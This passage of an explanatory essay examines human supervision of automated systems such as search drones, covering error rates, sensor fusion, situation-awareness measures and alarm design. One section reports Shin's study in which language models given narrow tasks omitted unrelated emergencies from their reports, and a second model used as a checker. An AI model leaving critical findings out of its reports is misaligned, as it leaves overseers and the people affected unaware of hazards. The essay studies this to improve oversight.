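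The train experiments measured ratings, which can differ from performance, and nobody had to stop a train. The participants were lay people with no deadline for their ratings, and danger was partly confounded with other features of the images. Railway staff might judge differently. But the experiments suggest that what a supervisor counts as an error may not match the detector's specification. A supervisor who dismisses a miss because the person was far from the tracks may be right about that train but fail to report a fault that matters for the next one.

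### Hazards outside the assigned task

Some of Müller's participants also complained that the AI had missed dangerous objects such as a pram on the tracks, though it was not meant to detect prams. H is the hit rate only for the targets the machine was assigned to detect. For anything else, the hit rate may be close to zero, whichever design is used.

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models also omit such hazards when they are able to report them. Shin compares this to inattentional blindness in people. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into the scan.

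Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. Shin gave each scenario to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic with three different instructions: give a detailed work-up of the nodule, report only the nodule, or report everything clinically significant. Another 36 scenarios described a car ahead and a separate road hazard. In an image test, Shin placed a star or a faint disc on pictures of the chest and asked the models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything visible. Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the hazard or object.

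| Material | Narrow task | Told to report nothing else | Open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology text | 8–53% | 0% | about 100% |
| Driving text | 58–97% | 8–33% | about 100% |
| Chest images with a star | 0–54% | not tested | 79–96% |

The ranges cover the four models. In the radiology scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version mentioned the emergency in only 8% and 9% of cases when asked about the nodule, while the two Anthropic models mentioned it in about half. When Shin later repeated the nodule task and checked whether the models had done it, they had completed it in 91% of cases, so a test of the assigned task alone would have revealed few problems. The driving hazards, which included a child entering the road, were easier to notice, and the models omitted them less often.

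Instructions also produce the effect in people, who miss the gorilla because they are busy with something else. Shin makes this point in reply to the objection that the models were merely following instructions. The objection seems right where the models were ordered to report nothing else, but weaker for the nodule work-up, which did not forbid anything. In either case, a supervisor who reads only the machine's report misses the emergency.

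Results from three larger models differed widely on 24 of the radiology scenarios. GPT-5's reports never mentioned the emergency under either restrictive instruction, but after Shin excluded empty answers, only 9 usable comparisons remained for one instruction and 21 for the other. Reports from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, sometimes with an explanation that leaving it out would be unethical. The exact rates are unlikely to hold for other systems, because results differed so much between developers and newer models are already in use. The scenarios were also artificial, and no human experts judged the answers. Anyone can still apply the method to another system by running the same input with a narrow instruction and an open one and comparing the reports.

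Shin also tried a remedy in which a second model checked the first model's narrow report against the original description for critical omissions. The second model caught all 24 emergencies, none of which the first had mentioned. In 24 scenarios without an emergency, it raised three false alerts, none of which contained an invented acute finding.

That is a good result for radiology cases where emergencies are common, but emergencies on the river are rare. If the second model kept the same false-alert rate of one in eight, it would raise about 1,200 false alerts in the 9,790 empty scenes where the drone had reported nothing, to find one missing swimmer. The true rate could be much lower or higher, since there were only 24 test cases, but it would have to be far lower before a commander could use the alerts.

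### Where the assumptions fail

In practice, the design helps determine *a*, *b* and *q*, which the formulas hold fixed across designs. *Agent Reliability Profiles* notes that the effect of human approval varies with workload, interface, familiarity and time. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. How well they detected errors depended on what they had learned beforehand and on how the information looked during the task. The experiments did not involve sensors, but *a* and *b* presumably also depend on a drone's display.

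*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the supervisor's task into steps. Evidence of an error must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. These steps determine *a* and *b*. The person must then be able to act, and an effective action must be feasible in the time left, which largely determines *q*. The map symbol without video provides no evidence of an error, so more training cannot help the supervisor detect one.

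Using one value of *q* for both designs also favors the veto. An approval request can often stay open until someone answers, while a veto window closes, so *q* may be higher under approval, though with more delay. The value of *q* probably also varies between alerts. If a boat capsizes and six people enter the water at once, the alerts arrive together, and the commander is least likely to answer each one in time just when most of the alerts are true.

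The values may also drift. A supervisor who learns that 22 alerts in 23 are false has reason to become more suspicious of them, which lowers both *a* and *b*. Long watches can make all three values worse through their effect on attention.

Correlated errors are harder to spot, because testing the commander on random pictures of the river doesn't show how often she will accept the drone's false alerts. Suppose she mistakes empty water for a person in 2% of random pictures, and the drone makes the same mistake 2% of the time. If she answers every alert, multiplying the two rates predicts about 4 false actions in 10,000 scenes. But the drone's false alerts show her the logs and buoys that look most like people. She may well accept a fifth of those, which would make 40 false actions. The formulas are correct only if *b* is measured on the machine's actual false alerts and *a* on its actual true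 ones.

The same thing happens with misses. The tenth swimmer was probably small, far away or half under water, and a commander watching live video has trouble seeing such a person too. If she and the drone rely on the same camera, fog obscures the view for both.

Human and machine errors that were independent can become correlated when the human sees the machine's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. Shin describes the model and its overseer as "two attention gates in series", so a hazard has to get through both to be noticed. An overseer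 who trusts the model's report may not look for what it leaves out.

Correlation also reduces the value of adding a checker. The model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* treats its sources of evidence as independent and adds their precisions (the inverses of their variances), so two equally good checkers are twice as precise as one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then by standard statistics two checkers are only a third more precise than one. A thermal camera, or a crew member watching from the bank, may therefore help the tenth swimmer more than a second expert watching the same video.

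## What the supervisor needs to know about the situation

A second camera or a lookout on the bank helps the commander only if she can tell what each has seen and whether they agree. Software usually combines their reports before she sees them. Her tablet then shows the machine's situation assessment, which is its estimate of what is happening. Her situation awareness is her own understanding of what is happening and what will happen next.

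Situation assessment by software and situation awareness in the operator can each exist without the other. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* counts scene understanding and the analysis of how a military force is organised as situation assessment, and a program can finish both while the operator is looking elsewhere. A commander who has just heard over the radio that a swimmer has climbed out is aware of the change even though the software is still tracking a person in the water.

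The machine's picture also has to suit the person who uses it. Wolfgang Koch's *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems* distinguishes a picture's "logical truth", its match with the actual situation, from its "ergonomic truth", its fit with the tasks, roles and abilities of the people who decide. For example, a map of 300 correctly labeled pieces of driftwood matches the situation well but fits the supervisor's task poorly.

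### Endsley's three levels, for the river and for the drone

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) adopts Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen soon. On the river, the commander perceives a person in the water and a rescue boat 800 metres away. She understands that the current is carrying the person towards a strainer, an obstruction that tends to trap people. She projects that the person will reach it before the boat does.

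A supervisor also needs to understand the machine at the same three levels, because it will act on its own estimate unless she intervenes. Research on explainable AI has extended the levels this way several times. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), they cover the current state of the world, the agent's current decision-making and its future behaviour. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) applies them to self-driving cars: users should know what the car decided, why, and what it will decide in the next similar state.

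*Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) defines the third level as "What if?", meaning how the system would react to a slightly different input. That version seems to suit supervision best. The commander can decide whether to cancel the drone's next action just by knowing what it is, but before leaving the drone alone for ten minutes, the commander has to know how it will react if fog comes in or the radio link fails.

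Agrawal and colleagues describe drones that normally fly home when their batteries run low. In a man-overboard scenario that came out of discussions with the US Navy, a drone that can float automatically disables this rule if it has found a victim and no other drone or rescue unit is nearby. When its battery dies, it lands on the water and serves as a beacon. A commander who knew only the normal rule could read the victim's position and the battery level correctly and still expect the drone to return to base. If she knew about the exception, she could decide whether to override it.

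A supervisor may also understand the scene but not how the machine has interpreted it, or the reverse. A commander may recognise a log on the video without realising that the drone has classified it as a person, so she sees no reason to cancel anything. Or she may know what the map shows and wrongly assume that it matches the river. The second mistake is probably harder to notice, since checking the map only confirms what she already thinks.

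Some researchers doubt that people build awareness in three steps. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* discusses an alternative account in which awareness is a cycle, and people's expectations direct what they look at next. Designers can still use the three levels as a checklist of what information to make available, but the levels are less reliable as a description of the order in which a supervisor will look for it.

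### From a measurement to a symbol on the map

Engineers use their own set of levels to describe the machine's side of the work. The best-known set comes from a working group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research body. *Multisource information fusion for critical infrastructure situation awareness* (Hall, 2012) defines six levels of data fusion, the process of combining data from several sources. The first two columns below follow Hall's definitions, and the third applies them to the river search.

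| JDL level | What the software does | What the map may no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| 0: source pre-processing | Prepares signals and images from each sensor | Faint shapes, glare, how noisy the original was |
| 1: object refinement | Combines data into one estimate of an object's location, characteristics and identity | Which sensors contributed, when, how far they disagreed, which other labels were possible |
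| 2: situation refinement | Interprets how objects relate to each other and their surroundings | Other interpretations, such as a rescuer from the boat instead of a victim |
| 3: threat refinement | Projects the situation forward and estimates its impact | The assumptions behind the forecast, other possible outcomes |
| 4: process refinement | Redirects sensors and adjusts the other levels | Places that the sensors have stopped watching |
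| 5: cognitive refinement | Adapts the system to its users' needs | Whatever the software ranked as unimportant |

Hall stresses that the levels exist to help people communicate, and that the processes overlap in real systems. The losses also don't follow the order of the levels. For example, level 4 may point the camera at another bend in the river before level 0 has an image to process.

The names have helped communication less than one might hope. Steinberg and Bowman relabel levels 1 to 3 as entity, situation and impact assessment in *Revisions to the JDL Data Fusion Model*. *Reclassifying Fusion*, a preprint that proposes replacing the hierarchy, counts at least ten naming schemes in use at the same time. Depending on the scheme, "Level 2" can mean situation assessment, feature fusion or decision fusion. In Endsley's scheme it means a person's comprehension, which a software supplier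 cannot deliver.

The age of an observation is one of the easier details to overlook when a display leaves it out. Tracking software commonly predicts where an object has moved between observations, so a swimmer's symbol can keep moving downstream on the map after the camera has lost sight of the swimmer. In a current of 1.5 metres per second, the symbol moves 90 metres in a minute. If the swimmer caught hold of a rock at the start of that minute, the symbol is now 90 metres from the swimmer but still looks up to date.

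The display can also hide the alternatives that the classifier rejected. Suppose the classifier gives "person" a score of 55%, "log" 40% and "buoy" 5%, and the map shows only "person". The commander cannot see that a log was nearly as likely. Some fusion methods preserve more of this uncertainty than others. *Modelling of Measuring Systems* (Schiering, Eichstädt et al., 2024) compares Bayesian probability with Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets one sensor support several hypotheses together. A blurred image can then count as evidence for "person or log" without the software dividing it between the two. Dempster–Shafer theory takes more computation, and its rule for combining evidence gives no defined result when two sources contradict each other completely, a conflict that a supervisor would especially want to know about.

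Merging reports can cause a miss even when every detector has worked. Agrawal and colleagues point out that when several drones report a victim, poor visibility and weak satellite signals make it hard to determine whether they have found the same person. If the software merges two swimmers into one track, the second swimmer disappears from the map. The commander might catch this by comparing the images, but only if the display shows that the symbol combines two sightings.

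Simplification is necessary because nobody could run a rescue from a list of pixel values. But when something seems odd, the commander has to be able to recover what the symbol leaves out.

### Two drones and one faulty input

Schiering and colleagues explain that combining sensors can reduce measurement uncertainty, extend the range of detection and lower the risk of failure. The reduction in uncertainty depends on the sensors making different errors.

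Two drones photograph the same swimmer from different angles. Each calculates her position from its own location and where its camera is pointing, and the result has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 metres in each direction. Both drones correct their own satellite-derived positions using a signal from the same ground station. Somebody entered that station's coordinates wrongly, which shifts both results 40 metres upstream.

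The two reported positions are only a few metres apart, so the software averages them into one track. Averaging reduces the random error from 6 metres to 6/√2, or 4.2 metres. The map draws a circle around the track that should contain the swimmer 95% of the time. Merging the positions shrinks the circle's radius from 14.7 metres to 10.4, even though the swimmer is about 40 metres from its centre.

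For *n* reports of equal quality, the uncertainty *u* of the average follows

*u*² = σ²/*n* + β²

where σ is the standard deviation of each report's own random error and β is the uncertainty of the error they share. Adding drones reduces only the first term. A hundred drones would shrink the circle to 1.5 metres if the software ignored β, and the swimmer would still be 40 metres away.

The software can include β only if someone has estimated it. A designer who trusts the ground station to within a metre would set β to 1, and the circle would grow from 10.4 metres to 10.7. Schiering and colleagues distinguish between random deviations, which engineers estimate from repeated measurements, and systematic influences of the equipment and its environment. Repeating the measurement through the same station does not reveal the systematic influences.

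If one drone had used a different correction, the two reports would have been about 40 metres apart, nearly five standard deviations of the expected difference. The software could then have refused to merge them or warned the commander. Because both drones used the same correction, their agreement is evidence that their cameras work but provides no evidence about the station.

Shared sources can inflate confidence that a target exists as well as confidence in its position. In the earlier river example, one alert multiplied the odds of a swimmer by 45, to about 1 to 22, or 4%. A second, independent alert of the same quality would multiply them by 45 again, to about 2 to 1, or 67%. If the second alert is only a copy of the first that arrived by another route, the odds should stay at 1 to 22, but software that counts it as new evidence will show 67%. Rumours, which Hall mentions among the problems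 with human observers, can have the same effect, because three callers who report a swimmer may all have read one post.

Listing the sources as "drone 1, drone 2" would not have exposed the faulty station. A track's provenance, the record of its origins, has to go back far enough to show any input the sources share. Schiering and colleagues see particular potential in combining lidar, ultrasound and radar, because their strengths and weaknesses differ. Using different kinds of sensor is not a sufficient safeguard, however, because a camera and a radar that take their position from the same station will share its error.

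### What the picture has to include

These failures suggest that a supervisor needs seven kinds of information. An approver in a human-in-the-loop design needs many of them too, but mostly for the one case waiting for approval.

| Information | What it tells the person | Approver | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and blind spots | Which parts of the river no sensor has examined | Not for judging a request | Yes |
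| Time since last observation | Whether the position is a sighting or a prediction | For the object in the request | For every track |
| Confidence | How likely the label is and what else it could be | For the object in the request | For every track that may lead to action |
| Provenance | Which sensors, corrections and maps the result depends on | For the object in the request | For every track that may lead to action |
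| Sensor health | Whether a lens has fogged or a link has failed | For the sensors behind the request | For all sensors, including silent ones |
| Raw data | What the camera or radar recorded | For the object in the request | On demand, including where there was no alert |
| Goal and next action | What the machine will do, when, and why | The proposed action and its purpose | Yes, before the action happens |

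An approver knows where to look because the request identifies the object and the proposed action. A supervisor often has to notice for herself that something needs attention. If the system announces an action and gives her time to veto it, her needs are closer to an approver's. But a drone may leave one bend of the river to search another without announcing it. A supervisor therefore particularly needs to know what the system has covered and what it will do next. An approver who is also responsible for the whole search needs this information too, because she is supervising the search as well as approving actions.

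To interpret an absence of alerts, the supervisor needs to know which areas the system has covered and whether its sensors were working. If a stretch of river produces no alerts, it may be empty, or the drone may have skipped it or flown over it with a wet lens. A map that shows only detections looks the same in all three cases.

A confidence percentage can look more exact than it is. Schiering and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty caused by random noise in the data and uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge, for example when the weather differs from anything in the training images. They also note that machine learning, unlike the science of measurement, has no agreed method for carrying uncertainties through a calculation. A classifier's score of 91% may therefore not mean that 91 in 100 such reports are correct. The commander would learn more from the score if the display also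 showed whether today's conditions resemble the classifier's test conditions.

Agrawal and colleagues want each drone to explain its behaviour on request by giving the information it had when it decided, the decision, and a rationale that people can understand. The commander can also send the drone to take more pictures from other heights and angles. This should work well for an approver checking a doubtful sighting, but it works less well for a supervisor who doesn't yet suspect a problem. The system therefore has to show her some information without being asked, and choosing what to show first is a separate design problem.

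One fairly easy way to check the machine's projections is to compare them with what happens next. In an air-traffic example from Gaube and colleagues, oversight tools do this for an AI system's predictions, using radar and data-link records of what the aircraft did. A drone system could similarly show where it predicted a minute ago that the swimmer would be now, alongside where the camera finds her. A large gap would suggest that the model of the current is wrong. This check would not reveal the faulty ground station, because that error shifts the prediction and the observation by the same 40 metres.

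A supervisor's access to raw data can conflict with other people's privacy. Koch describes an experimental system for finding someone who carries radioactive material through a crowd, for example at a railway station. Radiation sensors detect the material but not who has it, so the software combines their readings with camera tracks. It treats people as interchangeable moving points and collects no identifying biometrics until there is enough suspicion of one of them. Giving the supervisor free access to identifiable footage would defeat that protection, but without that access she has fewer ways to check whether the software has overlooked someone.

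### Koch's three tasks and the limits of reading everything

In an earlier paper, Koch asked two engineering questions about how to design tools for understanding a situation that people always master mentally and emotionally, and which principles help people responsibly use tools for acting on it. Koch (2023), in *Perspectives on AI-driven systems for multiple sensor data fusion*, turned these questions into tasks for designers and added a third. Designers must make automation that leaves people mentally and emotionally able to master each situation, identify technical principles for using AI responsibly where the ethical stakes are high, and ensure that the people in charge keep "full superiority" in what they know, what they decide and what actions are open to them.

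The third task is impossible if superiority of information means that the person has seen at least as much as the machine. In the river example, the drone took 10,000 photographs, and the commander would need more than eight hours to look through them at three seconds each. Six drones filming for one hour produce six hours of video. Even a small radar that checks 10,000 cells every four seconds makes 2,500 measurements a second.

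Koch's own account makes the literal reading hard to defend. In an opinion piece he calls somewhat provocative, Koch (2024) praises fusion software for processing data far faster than people naturally can. If a person could keep up, there would be little need for the software. Koch also writes that full explainability seems to be "an unfulfillable promise", so the supervisor can't count on checking the machine's reasoning instead of its data.

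Koch's work makes a weaker but more useful demand, that the picture be as reliable as possible and come with its "known unknowns". Koch's earlier paper adds that statements about the picture's limits and gaps must be accurate. An evaluator can test this by covering a lens during an exercise and checking whether the map marks the area as unobserved. The demand does not cover gaps that nobody has recognised. The wrong coordinates in the ground station, for example, would not have appeared among the known unknowns, because everyone thought they were right.

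Sampling can find some of those. If a wet lens had spoiled 10% of the photographs, a random sample of 50 would include at least one spoiled picture 99.5% of the time, and the commander could review it in two and a half minutes. Sampling is nearly useless for rare misses, and she was looking for one swimmer. Even if she checked 100 of the 9,790 scenes that had no alert and found nobody, the result would be compatible with a missed swimmer in up to 3% of them, or about 290 scenes.

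Designers can more easily give a person superiority in decision-making, because she can have the final word without having all the data. Koch accepts that some combat decisions must be automatic. In those cases, people decide in advance how to design the system and whether to use it, and an operator can still overrule it in a particular situation. Koch calls this operator the "human in the loop", although the operator's role is supervisory.

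An operator in that position often has less information than the system she is overruling. She has good grounds to overrule it when she has information the system lacks, such as a radio message from the boat, or when the picture shows her that the system's evidence is old, faulty or all from one source. In practice, superiority of information can perhaps mean no more than this, which is well short of "full".

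### Measuring what the supervisor knows

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) names situation awareness as one of four things a system must preserve for human oversight to work, along with predictability, time to intervene and a manageable load. Testers therefore need a way to measure situation awareness.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), an experimenter pauses a simulation, blanks the screens and asks the operator about the situation. The experimenter then scores the answers as right or wrong against the simulation's record of what was happening. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the technique detects differences between conditions better when the pauses come at random times than when the experimenter asks all the questions at the end.

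*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) used a modified version with 66 people supervising ground robots. Five times in each trial, the experimenters asked three questions about each robot, one each for perception, comprehension and projection. Each correct answer earned a point, for a maximum of 30. This total can hide an important weakness in a supervisor's awareness. Someone who always knew where the robots were and what they were doing, but never what they would do next, would score 20, the same as someone who got about a third of each kind of question wrong.

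*The Utility of Explainable AI* used multiple-choice questions with two to four options, so a person who guessed could expect to get between a quarter and a half of them right.

The most popular self-rating measure, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), requires no pause. After a trial, people rate ten aspects of the experience, and the experimenter combines the ratings as

SART = U − (D − S)

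where U is understanding of the situation, D is the demand on attention and S is the supply of attention. Suppose the commander's ratings, on seven-point scales, add up to U = 18, D = 8 and S = 20 while the map shows two separate sightings. Her score is 30. After the software merges them, the situation seems clearer and simpler, so U rises to 20 and D falls to 6. Her score is now 34, and the swimmer is still 40 metres from where she thinks.

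*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) uses SART, a self-rating of situation awareness, to compare people supervising ground vehicles with people supervising aircraft. These ratings can show which job leaves people feeling better informed, but testing whether they actually are requires questions with correct answers.

SAGAT could expose the commander's mistake, but only if the simulation includes the faulty ground station and the experimenter asks where the swimmer is. The experimenter should also ask where the software places her, because the difference between the two answers shows whether the commander has noticed that the map is wrong. In a trial where the machine makes no mistakes, both questions have the same answer, so a person who only reads the map can score full marks. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators*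 raises a related objection, that earlier measures for driving may reflect their designers' assumptions about what awareness is.

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, found SAGAT better validated than other measures, and more sensitive and more predictive of performance than questions asked while the task continues. But it raised doubts about how independent the supporting evidence was, and found that most other tools lacked rigorous validation. An older review, *Situation awareness measurement* (Salmon et al.), concluded that no valid and reliable technique yet existed for military command and control. Awareness is harder to measure in teams that include AI, because *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) predicts that these teams will need more complex models than those used for one person's awareness.

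Outside a simulator, the experimenter usually can't pause events to ask questions, and often nobody has a complete record of the true situation. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) explores estimating awareness from measurements of the operator's body instead of their answers, which would avoid the need to pause. Eye movements show some promise, since an earlier study found that where people fixed their gaze predicted their SAGAT scores. However, eye movements would presumably look much the same whether the operator was staring at the right symbol or the wrong one.

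A good awareness score does not guarantee good supervision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) ran a meta-analysis because of concerns that awareness may not capture enough of the mental processes behind performance. A commander may answer every question correctly and still cancel too late. She may also know nothing about five of her drones but happen to be watching the sixth when it makes a mistake.

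## How alerts and explanations should help the supervisor

When one of a commander's six drones is making a mistake, she may be watching another, but the software can alert her if it detects signs of trouble. It has to select which events deserve an alert, rank them when several happen together, and explain each one well enough for her to judge it. It also has to request her help when it can't continue alone. These alerts, explanations and requests all take up her attention, so adding more of them can leave her less informed.

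### An alarm for nervous zebras

*Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes software for a drone that follows and films herds of zebras, giraffes or wild horses. If the drone comes too close, the animals raise their heads to watch it and may then run, which distresses them and spoils the footage. One person can't easily fly the drone and watch every animal, so the software monitors the herd and warns the operator. It doesn't yet change the drone's flight, so the drone stays on course if the operator ignores a warning.

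For each frame of video, the published algorithm works as follows:

1. A detection model draws a box around each possible animal and gives it a confidence score. The software discards every box that scores 0.5 or less.
2. If no boxes remain, the display shows "no detections" and the software moves to the next frame.
3. Otherwise, a second model labels the behaviour of each remaining animal, with its own confidence score.
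4. The software counts the animals that the second model labels as vigilant with a confidence above 0.5. It divides this count by the number of remaining animals to get the herd's score, *S*.
5. The display is green if *S* is below half of a threshold θ, yellow from there up to θ, and red with a chime at θ or above. The operator sets θ with a slider, and the default is 0.3.

Suppose the first model draws boxes around ten zebras, and two of the boxes score below 0.5. Of the other eight zebras, the second model labels two as vigilant and three as grazing, all with high confidence. Its confidence is low for the last three. Then *S* = 2/8 = 0.25, and the display is yellow.

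In their main text, however, Kline and colleagues say that the software leaves animals with uncertain behaviour out of the calculation. That makes *S* = 2/5 = 0.4, and the display turns red. The algorithm in effect counts unclear animals as calm, whereas leaving them out assumes that they are vigilant at the same rate as the rest of the herd. A display that read "2 vigilant, 3 calm, 3 unclear" would let the operator decide how to treat the unclear animals.

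The score is also unstable for small herds. If one zebra in a herd of four raises its head, *S* is 1/4 and the display is yellow. If one of the grazing zebras then walks behind a bush, *S* becomes 1/3 and the alarm sounds, although no animal has changed its behaviour. Most of the herds in the recordings had between four and nine animals.

Under the text's rule, the chime sounds only after three consecutive frames with a high score, so that brief errors don't set it off. At 30 frames a second, that takes a tenth of a second. The rule filters out flicker in the labels, but not a zebra that looks up for a second and goes back to grazing, so the threshold has to allow for such glances. Kline and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.5 for herds that are used to people and 0.2 for herds that aren't, so the score of 0.25 would mean yellow for the first and red for the second.

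Researchers ran the software on recordings of seven missions. In the four where the animals fled, the score crossed the threshold 22 to 91 seconds beforehand (51 on average), which is enough time to slow down or retreat. They then simulated an operator who intervenes for five seconds after each alert. In the simulation, the herd spent about one second per mission alarmed, compared with 14 under manual piloting. The researchers acknowledge that recordings can't show whether backing off would have calmed the animals. They also don't report how many red alerts were false alarms, which an operator would want to know before relying on the chime.

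### What "no detections" can mean

The display shows "no detections" both when the drone films an empty plain and when it films eight zebras through heat haze and each box scores 0.45. The text describes notifying the operator of poor model performance in the second case, but the algorithm has no step that does so. An operator who thinks the herd has moved on might fly closer to look for it, which would be a serious mistake if the herd is still there.

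Showing the number of discarded boxes would help the operator distinguish these two cases. A message such as "None confirmed, eight possible" would prompt the operator to check the video. The count wouldn't help if thick haze kept the model from drawing any boxes, so the display also needs a measure of image quality that doesn't depend on detecting animals. A partial failure is harder to notice. If six of the eight zebras score below 0.5, the operator sees a normal-looking score based on only the other two.

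Designers can also have the system show how sure it is when it finds nothing. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* examines a subway baggage scanner that gives four levels of advice: danger, warning, possible-safe and safe. A "possibly empty" level would suit a system watching the hazy plain.

### Crying wolf

Most alarm designers fear a miss more than a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which designers set the threshold so low that the system reports the slightest deviation and most alarms are false. People then respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. People who can check alarms against other information may instead check every one. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that ignoring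 alarms harms safety and checking all of them harms productivity.

A graded alarm is meant to avoid both by showing how likely each alert is to be real. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, compared a binary alarm with two graded ones in a simulated chemical plant. The 44 students did arithmetic to order chemicals while an automatic checker inspected 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. After each alert, a student had five seconds to order a repair or ignore the alert, with no other evidence. All three systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones and gave 68 alerts each, differing only in how they divided the alerts into colours.

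| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were real | Average number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage (including green) | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage (including green) | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

With the binary alarm, students responded to just over half of the alerts, more or less blindly. With the graded alarms, they responded to fewer alerts in total but to every red one. They ordered fewer unnecessary repairs but did not let significantly fewer faulty containers through. Wiczorek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the same simulation, in which people responded to about 70% of binary alarms, 99% of red graded alarms and 31% of yellow warnings.

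The scoring probably explains part of this. Students lost two points for either ignoring a faulty container or repairing a sound one. With only 43% of binary alerts real, ignoring all 68 would have caused about 29 mistakes, and answering all of them about 39. The students knew the true percentages, so ignoring alarms was quite sensible. An alert is worth acting on if its chance of being real is above 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is how many times worse a miss is than an unnecessary action. The students' *k* was 1, so their threshold was 50%. For a rescue service that considers a miss 20 times worse, the threshold is about 5%, so even the palest yellow warning is worth checking.

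Researchers usually attribute people's responses to alarms to trust. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, note that recent research had not confirmed this link. If people partly weigh what they could lose, as the scoring suggests, telling them to trust the alarm more will have little effect.

It is also unclear whether the fourth stage helped. Students treated yellow much like green and amber much like red, so they may have used the four-stage alarm as a binary one. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that a binary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well. Set at the amber level, it would have given 34 alerts, about two thirds of them real. But it would have omitted the yellow warnings, which included about six real faults. That would be a loss for the supervisor of a search, who, unlike the students, can often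 check a doubtful alert against the video.

The cry-wolf effect doesn't always appear. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored both high- and low-reliability warnings. The paper cites simulator studies that found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. It also cites one in which drivers with an unreliable system coped better when it missed a hazard, because they had stopped depending on it.

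Adjusting the threshold to the case, as with the slider on the wildlife drone, is another way to remove false alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 people who used a patient monitor's default thresholds with 15 who used thresholds fitted to the patient's condition. The group with fitted thresholds got fewer alarms and answered a larger share of them. A higher response rate alone doesn't show that patients were safer, since that depends on which alarms disappeared.

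### Four drones at once

Even accurate alerts can be hard to follow when several arrive at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this problem with DroneResponse, the system from the river example. In a first design exercise, 26 students from a course on drone software watched recordings of simulated missions in which a drone might fly lower because of mist, start tracking a person, return home with a low battery or find a way around a no-fly zone. Each time, a box on the screen explained what the drone was doing and why. When several events happened at the same time, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all.

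Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then made four changes. They put the description of an event and the relevant video frames in one box, so the supervisor no longer had to search the screen for them. They showed this detailed box only when the drone's confidence in its decision was below a set level, and otherwise coloured the border of that drone's panel. They placed a short note beside the drone on the map giving the event and the drone's response, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. Finally, they added a blinking controller icon to a drone's panel when that drone needed a person to take control.

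Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested the new interface on 78 crowd workers, who each watched one of five 90-second videos, and on seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. They had scripted some of the drones' mistakes in the videos. They froze each video after a drone's explanation of its actions and asked the viewers what was happening.

| Events in the video | Mission status that workers understood correctly | Median workload rating |
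|---|---|---|
| One drone tracks an object it has mistaken for a person | 23% | 66 |
| One drone correctly reports mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Two events, one of them false, with short notes | 39.5% | 86 |
| Two events, one of them false, with detailed boxes | 32% | 84.5 |
| Two real events, one of which needs a person to take over | 49% | 74 |

When two events coincided and one was false, 64% of workers who saw short notes noticed and understood both, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed boxes. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations should be minimal when events coincide. This is plausible, but about 16 workers watched each video on average, so the difference is only two or three people. The workers' comments are better evidence for the conclusion. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and only about 20% of the workers who watched these two videos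 reported looking at both drones' video streams. When there was only one event, more than 80% looked at the stream or wanted to.

The study is five years old, and it used made-up drone mistakes, so it didn't measure how often drones make them. Its findings about people trying to read four panels at once are probably less outdated than the drones.

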